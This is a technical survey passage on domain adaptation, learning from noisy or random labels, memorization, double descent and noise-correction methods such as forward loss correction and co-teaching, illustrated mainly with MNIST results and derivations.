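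The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A label classifier predicts the digit from those numbers, and a domain classifier predicts whether the image is from the source or the target. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 images, half from the source and half from the target, and compute their features.
2. Compute the label loss $L_y$ on the source images only, since the target images have no labels.
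3. Compute the domain loss $L_d$ on all the images.
4. Adjust the label classifier to reduce $L_y$ and the domain classifier to reduce $L_d$, as in ordinary training.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce $L_y$ but increase $L_d$.

The last step needs only one unusual component, a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, by $-\lambda$. With learning rate $\mu$ and feature-extractor weights $\theta_f$, the update is

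$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

Without the minus sign before $\lambda$, the extractor would learn to make the two collections easier to tell apart. Ganin and his co-authors raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is unreliable early in training. After training, they discard the domain classifier and use the other two parts to read target digits.

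The method rests on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it says that for any classifier $h$

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \beta$$

Here $R_T$ and $R_S$ are the error rates on target and source, $d(S,T)$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two collections apart, and $\beta$ is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on both. Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms on the right. $\beta$ also depends on the features, but the training does nothing to keep it small. If the target's 3s end up with the same features as the source's 8s, the domain classifier can't separate the collections, but the label classifier labels those 3s as 8s.

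Label shift makes such mismatches more likely. If the target has twice the proportion of 1s that the source has, the two sets of features can match overall only if some of the target's 1s have features like those of other digits in the source.

The table gives the 2015 results in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the gap between no adaptation and full target labels the method closed.

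| Training → test | Without adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56 |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43 |

These gains are large and depended little on the target labels. Ganin et al. did not tune the schedule for $\lambda$, and they chose the learning-rate schedule by its results on the source. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On SVHN to MNIST, the gain grew from 11.9 points in the 2014 paper to 19.0 in the 2015 paper, and more than half of that increase came from the baseline dropping from 59.2 to 54.9 percent.

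Ganin and colleagues reported that the method failed on MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25 percent, the same as without adaptation. The 2024 analysis, which re-ran a related adversarial method, found a similar pattern, with accuracy rising by 26 points on MNIST to USPS and falling slightly on USPS to SVHN. Adaptation also lowered accuracy on the source collection. A network adapted from SVHN to another collection lost 50 points on SVHN in one case and 9 in the other.

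### How a shift creates label noise

Another approach is to label the target images with the source-trained model and then train a new model on those labels, called pseudo-labels. Many of the pseudo-labels will be wrong, and Morerio and colleagues, who call these errors "shift noise", asked whether a network can learn to ignore them, as networks often can when the errors are random.

Shift noise is instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends on the image. The source model gives similar images similar labels, so its errors cluster, and it mislabels some digits far more often than others. For some digits, a wrong label may even be more common than the correct one.

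Morerio and his co-authors measured its structure with the confusion matrix $M$, which counts how often each true digit received each label:

$$\delta_A(M) = \frac{\lVert M - M^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F}{2\lVert M\rVert_F}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if 3s become 5s as often as 5s become 3s. It was 0.374 for MNIST to SVHN and 0.157 for the same amount of uniform noise. The uniform figure isn't near zero, probably because SVHN has unequal numbers of each digit. The score is a limited measure of structure because it would be zero even if every error were a swap between 3 and 5, as long as both directions were equally common.

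They then trained a new network from scratch on the pseudo-labels, and another on labels with an equal amount of uniform noise. To match a label accuracy $a$ with ten classes, they redrew a fraction $n = \frac{10}{9}(1-a)$ of the true labels at random. For MNIST to SVHN, where only 30 percent of the pseudo-labels were correct, they redrew 78 percent. The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, against the true labels of its training images.

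| Source → target | Correct pseudo-labels | After training on pseudo-labels | After training on equal uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 81.9 | 80.7 | 91.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 66.9 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| USPS → MNIST | 60.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 55.0 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 30.0 | 32.1 | 29.3 |

The networks reproduced the pseudo-label errors almost exactly on all five pairs, but they corrected many of the uniform errors on four of the pairs. This is probably because a convolutional network produced the pseudo-labels, so a similar network can learn the rule behind them. The uniform errors are random, so a network can fit them only by memorizing individual images.

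Deeper networks did not help. Rolnick and colleagues had found deep residual networks, whose layers have shortcut connections, especially resistant to uniform noise, so Morerio and colleagues trained residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers on the MNIST-to-SVHN pseudo-labels. All three fitted nearly 100 percent of the pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones, and ended with about 30 percent accuracy against the true labels.

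This is good evidence that depth alone doesn't filter out shift noise, but using MNIST to SVHN weakens the contrast with uniform noise. It is the only pair on which the small network also failed to resist uniform noise, and the paper reports no uniform-noise run for the residual networks. Morerio and his co-authors conclude that the kind of noise matters and the amount does not. Their other four pairs support the claim about kind, but the 29.3 percent in the last row contradicts the claim about amount.

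Their remedy uses a conditional GAN, an image generator that produces a requested digit. When trained on the MNIST-to-SVHN pseudo-labels, it produced the requested digit 42 percent of the time, although only 30 percent of those labels were correct. They then alternated between training the classifier on generated images and training the generator on the classifier's new labels. Accuracy on SVHN test images rose from 31.4 to 63.4 percent, and accuracy for SVHN to MNIST reached 97.3 percent. On MNIST to USPS, where the generator had not reduced the errors, the method reached about 90 percent, while several other methods exceeded 95 percent. They tested only digits and left larger benchmarks to future work because generators for high-resolution images were too expensive to train.

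### Results on larger adaptation benchmarks

Gains on digit pairs have only partly carried over to other datasets. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and tested domain-adversarial training on six of them. It did not beat ERM on any of the six. On tumour slides from a new hospital, ERM was 82.0 percent accurate and domain-adversarial training 68.4 percent, though both figures varied by several points between random seeds. On satellite images the two were nearly equal, at 34.8 and 34.6 percent in the worst region. A faulty implementation probably does not explain these results, because the same code beat ERM on a standard benchmark that trains on photographs and tests on sketches.

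In the same study, results with pseudo-labels depended greatly on the details of the procedure. A method that relabels the images continually from the start of training reached only 67.7 percent on the tumour slides. Noisy Student, which trains one model fully before using its labels to train the next and alters the images heavily, reached 86.7 percent. Errors in pseudo-labels evidently do not always prevent a model from learning well.

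The more recent *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on digits and larger datasets under one protocol, with every method tuned without target labels. It includes Office31 and OfficeHome, which contain pictures of everyday objects in 31 and 65 classes, and a set of brain-signal recordings. The table shows accuracy in percent for domain-adversarial training, DeepCORAL, which matches the correlations between features in the two domains, and MCC, which penalizes predictions that spread probability across classes.

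| Data | Without adaptation | Domain-adversarial | DeepCORAL | MCC | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 85 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 98 |
| Office31 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 83 | 96 |
| OfficeHome | 58 | 59 | 59 | 66 | 83 |
| Brain signals | 54 | 41 | 54 | 53 | 56 |

Domain-adversarial training closed over a third of the gap on digits, about a tenth on Office31 and almost none on OfficeHome, and it seriously hurt performance on brain signals. DeepCORAL and MCC scored about the same on the digit pair but differed by six or seven points on the object pictures. These results call for some caution because Lalou and colleagues ran the deep methods on a single split of the data. The object classifiers also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may have left less room for adaptation to improve them.

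Differences in how models were selected explain part of the gap between published gains and these modest ones. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that most of the adaptation papers it discusses chose their final models by accuracy on target labels, which a real user of unsupervised adaptation would not have. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) found that choosing without those labels usually lowers accuracy by more than the gap between the best methods and the baseline. Digit results have the same problem. The 2018 survey lists scores of 76.5 and 81.7 percent on MNIST to SVHN for two methods tuned on some labelled SVHN images, so these scores are not comparable with the 63.4 percent that Morerio and colleagues reached without any such images.

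Since then, better pretraining and more varied source data have become strong alternatives to adaptation. *VFM-UDA++* (2025) studies models that label every pixel of a street scene, trained on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones. Models are scored by mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Without adaptation, a large pretrained model scored between 46.4 and 59.7 when trained on any one of three synthetic datasets. Trained on all three, it scored 72.2, higher than some earlier adaptation methods. The paper's full method, which adapts to unlabelled real images, reached 82.2, so adaptation still appears to help on this task. The benefit of combining datasets fits what Ganin and Lempitsky saw with SVHN, where training on the more varied collection produced the network that transferred better.

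## Training digit classifiers on random labels

Morerio and colleagues found that networks copy the systematic errors in pseudo-labels but correct many random ones. Other researchers have found that a network can learn to recognize digits when almost nine labels in ten are wrong, but that networks can also memorize entirely random labels. Whether a network learns the digits or memorizes the labels depends on how many correctly labeled examples there are, how large the network is and how long it trains.

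### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added $\alpha$ randomly labelled examples to the training set for each correctly labelled one, drawing the random labels uniformly from all the classes. On MNIST, $\alpha$ went up to 100. They trained networks in the ordinary way, with no method for finding or correcting the errors, and tested them on clean labels.

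MNIST has too few images to supply a new one for every random label, so the experiment reused images. Each image appeared once with its correct label and $\alpha$ times with a random one. To check that the reuse made no difference, a second experiment took 2,500 correctly labeled digits and compared adding random labels on the same images with adding random labels on other MNIST images. The results were essentially identical. But MNIST's 60,000 training images allow at most 23 new images for each of the 2,500, so the check can't have covered a ratio of 100 random labels to each correct one.

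With 100 random labels for every clean one, each image has 101 labels. On average, 10 of the random labels are also correct, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels (10.9 percent) and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10 (9.9 percent). About 89 percent of the labels are wrong. If 90 percent were wrong, with symmetric noise over ten classes, the labels would contain no information about the correct digit.

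A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91 percent of the test digits correctly. A perceptron, which has no hidden layer, managed about 40 percent, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Networks with hidden layers but no convolutions lost accuracy more slowly than the perceptron but faster than the convolutional network.

The 91 percent depends on choosing a good learning rate. At each noise level, Rolnick and colleagues trained models with learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and kept the one that performed best. They mention no separate validation set. Choosing among four models inflates a score on 10,000 images very little, but someone with only noisy labels would struggle to make the same choice. If there are $\alpha$ random labels for each correct one, a network with true accuracy $a$ matches a fraction $(a + \alpha/10)/(1+\alpha)$ of all the labels. At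 100 to 1, networks that are 91 and 81 percent accurate would match 10.80 and 10.70 percent of them. Even with 100,000 held-out noisy labels, the standard error of each figure would be as large as the difference between them.

### Why such a small lead is enough

The correct digit's lead of one label is too small to identify it reliably on a single image. The number of random labels for each digit varies by about three from image to image, so the correct digit is the most common label on only about one image in six. A network that memorized each image's labels separately would do little better than guessing.

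The correct label's lead becomes clear when labels are added up across many images of the same digit. About 6,000 images of a 7 together have 66,000 labels of "7" and 60,000 of each other digit. That difference of 6,000 is much larger than the difference of about 350 that chance would typically produce. Because one 7 looks much like another, a network that gives similar images similar scores in effect adds up their labels.

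The adding up happens in the gradient. For the usual loss, the derivative with respect to the score for digit $k$ is the probability that the network gives to $k$, minus the share of labels that are $k$. Early in training, every digit has a probability of about 0.1. With clean labels the derivative is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$ for the correct digit and $+0.1$ for each of the others. With 100 random labels per clean one, it averages

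$$0.1 - \tfrac{11}{101} \approx -0.0089 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 - \tfrac{10}{101} \approx +0.0010$$

Both values are exactly 1/101 of the clean ones. The random labels push equally towards every digit, so they cancel out and leave a much weaker signal in the same direction.

Rolnick and his co-authors wrote down the loss that results when this cancellation is perfect. With $m$ classes and $\hat y_k$ for the probability of class $k$, the average loss on an image is

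$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[-\log \hat y_{\text{true}} - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log \hat y_k\right]$$

The second term is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong digit. At $\alpha = 100$, the ideal network gives the correct digit a probability of 10.9 percent and each other digit 9.9 percent. Its prediction still counts as correct, because accuracy depends only on which digit has the highest probability.

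Real training uses small batches, in which the random labels cancel only partly. A batch of 128 examples contains on average 1.3 whose labels are guaranteed clean. In a test with a two-layer convolutional network and batches of 32 to 256, larger batches gave better accuracy under noise. The researchers then trained on $H_\alpha$ directly, which simulates an infinitely large batch, and accuracy no longer fell as $\alpha$ rose. This is strong evidence that incomplete cancellation causes the drop in accuracy, because training on $H_\alpha$ removes the random fluctuations of the noise but keeps its average effect. The result suggests using larger batches and lower learning rates when labels are noisy.

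### The number of clean labels required

Dilution adds random labels without removing any clean ones, but the network still needs more clean labels as the noise increases. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training sets contained about 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Data beyond the required amount improved accuracy very little.

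Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of clean labels required rises slightly faster than in proportion to the noise ratio $\alpha$, the number of random labels per clean label. A simple counting argument gives almost the same result. With $N$ labels in total, the correct digit's lead over the others is proportional to $N/(1+\alpha)$, and chance fluctuations are proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. To keep the lead equally large relative to the fluctuations, $N$ has to grow as $(1+\alpha)^2$, so the number of clean labels, $N/(1+\alpha)$, has to grow as $1+\alpha$. Raising the noise ratio from 10 to 50 should therefore multiply the number of clean labels required by 51/11, or 4.6, which is close to the observed factor of about 5.

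Most studies of label noise replace clean labels instead, so more noise also means fewer clean examples. If a researcher overwrote labels in a set of 60,000 until there were 50 random labels for each clean one, only about 1,200 clean labels would remain, far fewer than the 10,000 needed for 90 percent accuracy. At 10 to 1, about 5,500 would remain, more than enough. Interpolation between the two thresholds puts the drop below 90 percent accuracy at a ratio of about 17 to 1, when 85 percent of the labels are wrong.

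The two kinds of experiment are therefore consistent, even when networks are robust in one and fail in the other at the same noise rate. Losing clean examples does more damage than adding mislabeled ones. Rolnick and his co-authors claim robustness to essentially any amount of noise only if there are enough clean labels, and they note that clean labels are always better than the same number of noisy ones.

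### Structured noise and photographs

Human errors are rarely uniform, so the same researchers also tried class-dependent noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. A parameter $\delta$ set how strongly the errors were concentrated on particular digits. At $\delta = 0$ the noise was uniform, and at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong digit was as likely as the correct one. In separate runs, the errors were concentrated on the digits a network most often confuses with the correct one, the digits it least often confuses with it, or random digits.

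Accuracy stayed close to the result for uniform noise until $\delta$ was nearly 1. Noise that favoured random digits reduced accuracy slightly more than noise that favoured easily confused ones. Accuracy depended on whether the correct label stayed the most common, even by a small margin, as the counting argument would suggest. However, none of these label errors depended on the individual image. When errors cluster on similar images, as they do in pseudo-labels, pooling the labels reinforces the mistake.

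The table shows the results on larger datasets. The fourth column, calculated from the noise ratio, is the frequency of the correct label divided by the frequency of any one wrong label.

| Dataset | Classes | Random labels per clean label | Lead of the correct label | Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 1.1 times | 4-layer convolutional | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 2 times | 101-layer residual | 85 |
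| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 201 times | 18-layer residual | 70 (top five) |

The effect also appeared with photographs, but under much milder noise. On ImageNet, the random labels are spread over 1,000 classes, so each wrong class gets very few. The ImageNet score is also more lenient, since an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. Only the digit results show that a network can still learn when the correct label is barely more common than each wrong one.

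The main experiments by Rolnick and his colleagues may overstate the harm from irrelevant data. In another experiment, they diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Randomly labelled white noise did not lower accuracy. A network can learn to treat such images separately, so their labels interfere less with what it learns about the real classes.

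### Fitting labels that contain no information

Networks that tolerate random labels can still memorize them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing their settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, fitted 100 percent of the random labels and got 9.78 percent of test images right, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, it also fitted 100 percent of the training set but got 85.75 percent of test images right.

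A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34 percent of the random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

The same network, trained in the same way, fits both true and random labels, so a close fit to the training data is not by itself evidence that the network has found a real pattern. These results ruled out the explanation that networks work on new images because they cannot fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For MNIST that comes to 120,784 parameters. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training did find weights that fit random labels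 in the experiments.

Regularization, the use of penalties or random disturbances to prevent overfitting, did not explain the difference either. The network still fitted about 90 percent of random labels on ImageNet with its usual regularizers on. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels generalized reasonably well without any regularizers. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which failed to converge on random labels.

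According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, these findings show that error bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and that useful bounds must also account for the data, the training algorithm or the size of the weights. The text does not take them as evidence that deep networks cannot generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes it as a puzzle that fitting the training data perfectly can do so little harm.

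Rolnick's networks could not have memorized their labels in this way, because the same image appeared many times with different labels and a classifier gives only one answer per image. Zhang's networks saw each image with one fixed label, so they could fit every label perfectly. When Zhang and his co-authors randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the noise until it reached the 90 percent expected from guessing. A network can therefore memorize wrong labels and still keep part of what it learned from the right ones.

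### Regular patterns before exceptions

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied when networks memorize during training. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, giving random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images. On both datasets, accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the wrong ones. The networks learned patterns shared by many images before they learned individual exceptions.

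In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they trained a network 100 times, each time for a single pass over the data from a different random starting point. With real labels, the network classified some images correctly in almost every run and others in almost none. With random labels, how often it was correct varied much less from image to image. If the network memorized every image individually, there would be no reason for some real images to be consistently easier than others.

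Stopping training early is therefore an easy defence against random label noise, although choosing when to stop requires some reliable labels. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed memorization of random CIFAR-10 labels with little effect on validation accuracy with real labels. This qualifies Zhang's conclusion about regularization, since a regularizer that can't prevent memorization may still delay it.

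Arpit and his co-authors found that 4,096 hidden units per layer were almost enough for the best validation accuracy on clean MNIST, but that MNIST with noise required more. They suggest that a larger network can fit the wrong labels without disturbing what it has learned about the rest of the data. When they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, however, they saw no relationship between network size and validation accuracy.

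What a network learns from random labels can be useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on random CIFAR-10 labels sometimes helped a network learn new images afterwards and sometimes hurt it. The network evidently learns some of the regularities in the images even when the labels are meaningless.

### Double descent on MNIST

In the standard textbook account, test error falls and then rises as a model grows, because a small model misses real patterns and a large one also fits chance patterns in the training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that test error can instead peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training label, and then fall again for larger models. They called this pattern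 double descent.

Their clearest example uses random Fourier features on 10,000 MNIST digits. This model passes each image through $N$ fixed, random functions and fits only the coefficients that combine their outputs. With $N$ well below 10,000, test error followed the textbook curve, falling and then rising as $N$ grew. At $N = 10{,}000$, the model fitted the training set exactly and had no predictive ability. As $N$ grew further, test error fell dramatically, eventually below that of the best model with $N$ under 10,000.

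The explanation lies in which solution training selects. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of feature values, with one row per image, and let $y$ be the labels. When $N > n$, many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, and Belkin and his co-authors take the shortest:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \|a\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi a = y$$

If the labels contain errors $e$, the coefficients can change by as much as $\|e\|_2 / s_{\min}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of $\Phi$. When $N \approx n$, $s_{\min}$ is close to zero, and the only coefficients that fit the labels can be very large and nearly cancel each other. Adding features allows solutions with smaller coefficients, which usually give smoother functions. In the MNIST experiment, the length of $\hat a$ peaked at the threshold and fell beyond it, which is consistent with this explanation.

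*Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) tested the explanation by changing which solution training favoured. It used a similar model on 3,000 MNIST digits but pulled the coefficients towards a random point at distance $R$ from zero. At $R = 0$, the double descent appeared. As $R$ increased, the large models got worse and the curve came closer to the textbook prediction, so extra parameters evidently help only if training also favours simple solutions.

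Belkin and colleagues found a similar peak in ordinary networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was about 40,000 parameters, the number of digits times the number of classes, or about 50 hidden units. A weakness of this experiment is that the training procedure changed at the threshold, just where the peak appeared. Below the threshold, each network started from the weights of the next smaller one, while above it every network started from random weights. When all the networks started from random weights, the results varied more between runs but still showed double descent.

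Belkin and his colleagues found a peak on MNIST without adding label noise, and almost all of MNIST's own labels are correct. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), however, found no peak for fully connected networks on MNIST without added noise, and suggested that easy tasks may not produce one. Belkin and his colleagues used a small training set and squared loss, either of which may have made a peak easier to see. They warn that the peak is narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few network sizes can miss it.

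### The position of the peak in MNIST-1D

Greydanus reproduced double descent on MNIST-1D in a few hours of work. He made each example in the dataset from one of ten hand-drawn patterns of 12 points, one for each digit. He padded the pattern with extra points, moved it to a random position, rescaled and slanted it, added smoothed random noise, and reduced it to 40 points. An experienced person classified about 96 percent of the examples correctly, slightly more than Greydanus's convolutional network did.

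The peak was clear in a fully connected network and much weaker in a convolutional one. Its position also depended on the loss. For $n$ training examples and $K$ classes, the threshold with squared error was at $nK$ parameters, as Belkin had found. With the negative log-likelihood that most classifiers use, it was at only $n$ parameters. MNIST-1D has 4,000 training examples and ten classes, so these thresholds are 40,000 and 4,000 parameters, respectively.

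*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) supports the $nK$ rule for squared error with a mathematical analysis. Greydanus's rule for the other loss is based on an observation on one small dataset, though a result on ImageNet photographs is consistent with it. Belkin and his co-authors estimated that interpolating ImageNet might take about a billion parameters, which is $nK$ for a million examples and a thousand classes. But the Inception network that fitted 95 percent of Zhang's random ImageNet labels has only about 25 million parameters, which is far below $nK$ and well above $n$.

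### Label noise and the peak in larger networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed that the peak also occurs in modern networks. They trained residual networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Transformers on translation. To add noise, they gave each training image a random incorrect label with a fixed probability.

On clean CIFAR-10, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold. With added label noise, it peaked there instead, and the peak grew taller and moved towards larger networks as the noise increased. The peak moves because wrong labels are harder to fit and so require a larger network. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 10 and 20 percent noise, and *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) repeats the conclusion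 that more noise makes the peak higher.

However, the peaks don't require added label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues saw them on CIFAR-100 and in translation without adding any. They regard noise as one way of making the task harder for the model to represent. The linear analysis is compatible with this, since real structure that the model can't express disturbs the fit much as random errors do.

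They also generalized the idea of model size. For a training procedure $T$, they define its effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC}_\varepsilon(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

In practice they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. They hypothesize that a larger model, or any other change that raises this number, reduces test error unless the number is close to the size of the training set, in which case the change may help or hurt.

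Because longer training also raises effective complexity, the hypothesis predicts a peak in test error over time as well. As predicted, the test error of large residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise fell, rose and fell again as training continued. Arpit reported that validation accuracy declined as the network fitted the noise, but did not report a later recovery. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found strong double descent over training time only when more than about 2.5 percent of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and little or none at any noise level in narrower networks.

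More training data can even increase test error, because it moves the threshold towards larger models, and a model that was past the peak may end up at it. In one translation experiment, some Transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. This happens only in models near the threshold that are trained to completion. Stopping training when test error is lowest usually removes the peak, although one remained on CIFAR-100.

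Double descent was thus seen on digits and again in larger networks and on other tasks. The evidence for its cause is weaker in those networks than in the linear models. Nakkiran and his co-authors call the mechanism in deep networks an important open question and offer the linear explanation as an intuition. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) adds some support from convolutional networks. Small networks fitted mostly the clean labels and almost none of the wrong ones, while networks near the threshold began to fit both. The loss around each training image was least stable at the threshold, especially for images with wrong labels.

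The second descent may not continue indefinitely. Xue et al. (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, report a "final ascent", in which heavy label noise makes test error rise again in very wide networks. They found it on MNIST, in residual networks and vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on car photographs with real labelling errors. Randomly removing trainable parameters improved accuracy, while stronger weight penalties and methods designed to resist label noise made the ascent worse. Rolnick's larger networks were more robust to noise than his smaller ones, but he compared only a few architectures, so his results don't show that widening a network always helps.

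## Noise-correction methods and the difference between simulated and human labelling errors

A large network that trains long enough will fit wrong labels along with right ones, so researchers have designed training methods to reduce the effect of the wrong ones. Two of the best known, forward loss correction and co-teaching, did very well in early tests on MNIST, where experimenters changed labels at random with probabilities that depended only on the true digit. The errors that people and search engines make also depend on the image, and on those errors the methods' advantages are smaller and their ranking can change.

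### Forward loss correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, start from the transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ receives the label $j$. Ordinary training compares the recorded label with the network's prediction of the true class. Forward correction uses $T$ to turn that prediction into a prediction of the recorded label, and compares the two labels. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, the corrected loss for recorded label $j$ is

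$$\ell_{\text{forward}} = -\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,\hat p_i$$

Take the earlier example with the digits 1, 7 and 9, in which labellers call 25 percent of 7s a 1 and 5 percent a 9. Suppose the network sees a 7 and gives the three digits probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The predicted probabilities of the recorded labels are then

$$T^{\mathsf T}\hat p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.10 & 0.70 & 0.10 \\ 0 & 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.05 \\ 0.90 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.27 \\ 0.64 \\ 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

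If someone has labelled this 7 as a 1, the ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, and the corrected loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.3$. The penalty for predicting 7 is smaller after correction because the matrix gives this labelling error a fairly high probability.

Over many 7s, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network outputs the label frequencies, (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The corrected loss is lowest when it outputs the right answer, (0, 1, 0). Patrini and colleagues prove more generally that if $T$ is correct and invertible, and the network is flexible enough, minimizing the corrected loss on unlimited noisy data gives the same classifier as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean data.

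In this example both networks would still choose 7. The correction makes the most difference when a wrong label outnumbers the right one. In their MNIST experiment, Patrini and colleagues relabelled some 2s as 7s, 3s as 8s, 7s as 1s, 5s as 6s and 6s as 5s. With 20 percent of those digits relabelled, ordinary training reached 97.5 percent accuracy and forward correction 97.7. With 60 percent relabelled, the most common label was wrong for five of the ten digits. Ordinary training fell to 53.0 percent, about what one would expect from a network that learns the most common label for each digit, while forward correction with the true matrix still reached 97.3 percent. The matrix supplied information that the labels lacked, because swapping 5s and 6s 60 percent of the time gives the same labels as exchanging the names of the two digits and then swapping them 40 percent of the time.

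### Estimating the matrix

A real user seldom knows $T$. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy data:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class $i$, find an image to which this network gives a very high probability of the label $i$, and treat it as a certain example of that class.
3. Use the network's label probabilities for that image as row $i$ of the matrix.
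4. Train again with the corrected loss.

The table gives accuracy in percent under noise that relabels 60 percent of the images in each affected class. The CIFAR results come from single runs.

| Data | No added noise | Ordinary training | Estimated matrix | True matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 | 53.0 | 64.9 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 68.4 |

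The estimate fails here because step 2 picks the wrong images. On MNIST, a 2 gets the label 7 with probability 0.6, while a real 7 gets it with probability 0.4. The image most confidently labelled 7 is therefore a 2. For the same reason, the image most confidently labelled 5 is a 6, and the one most confidently labelled 6 is a 5. With the resulting matrix, the corrected network should misread 5s, 6s and 7s, and have no basis for classifying a 2 as a 2 rather than a 7. Its accuracy would then be roughly 60 to 70 percent, depending on how it classifies the 2s. The reported accuracy of 64.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, fits this well. On CIFAR-100, where the noise moves every class into the next one in its group, the method picks the wrong image for every class and brings no improvement.

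### Co-teaching

Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, introduced, does without a matrix. It trains two networks of the same design from different random starting weights and has each choose training images for the other. For every batch of 128 images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image.
2. Each network picks the images with the lowest loss, up to a fixed share of the batch.
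3. Each network updates its weights using only the images that the other one picked.

The share depends on the noise rate $\tau$ and on $t$, the number of passes over the data so far:

$$R(t) = 1 - \tau\,\min\!\left(\frac{t}{10},\, 1\right)$$

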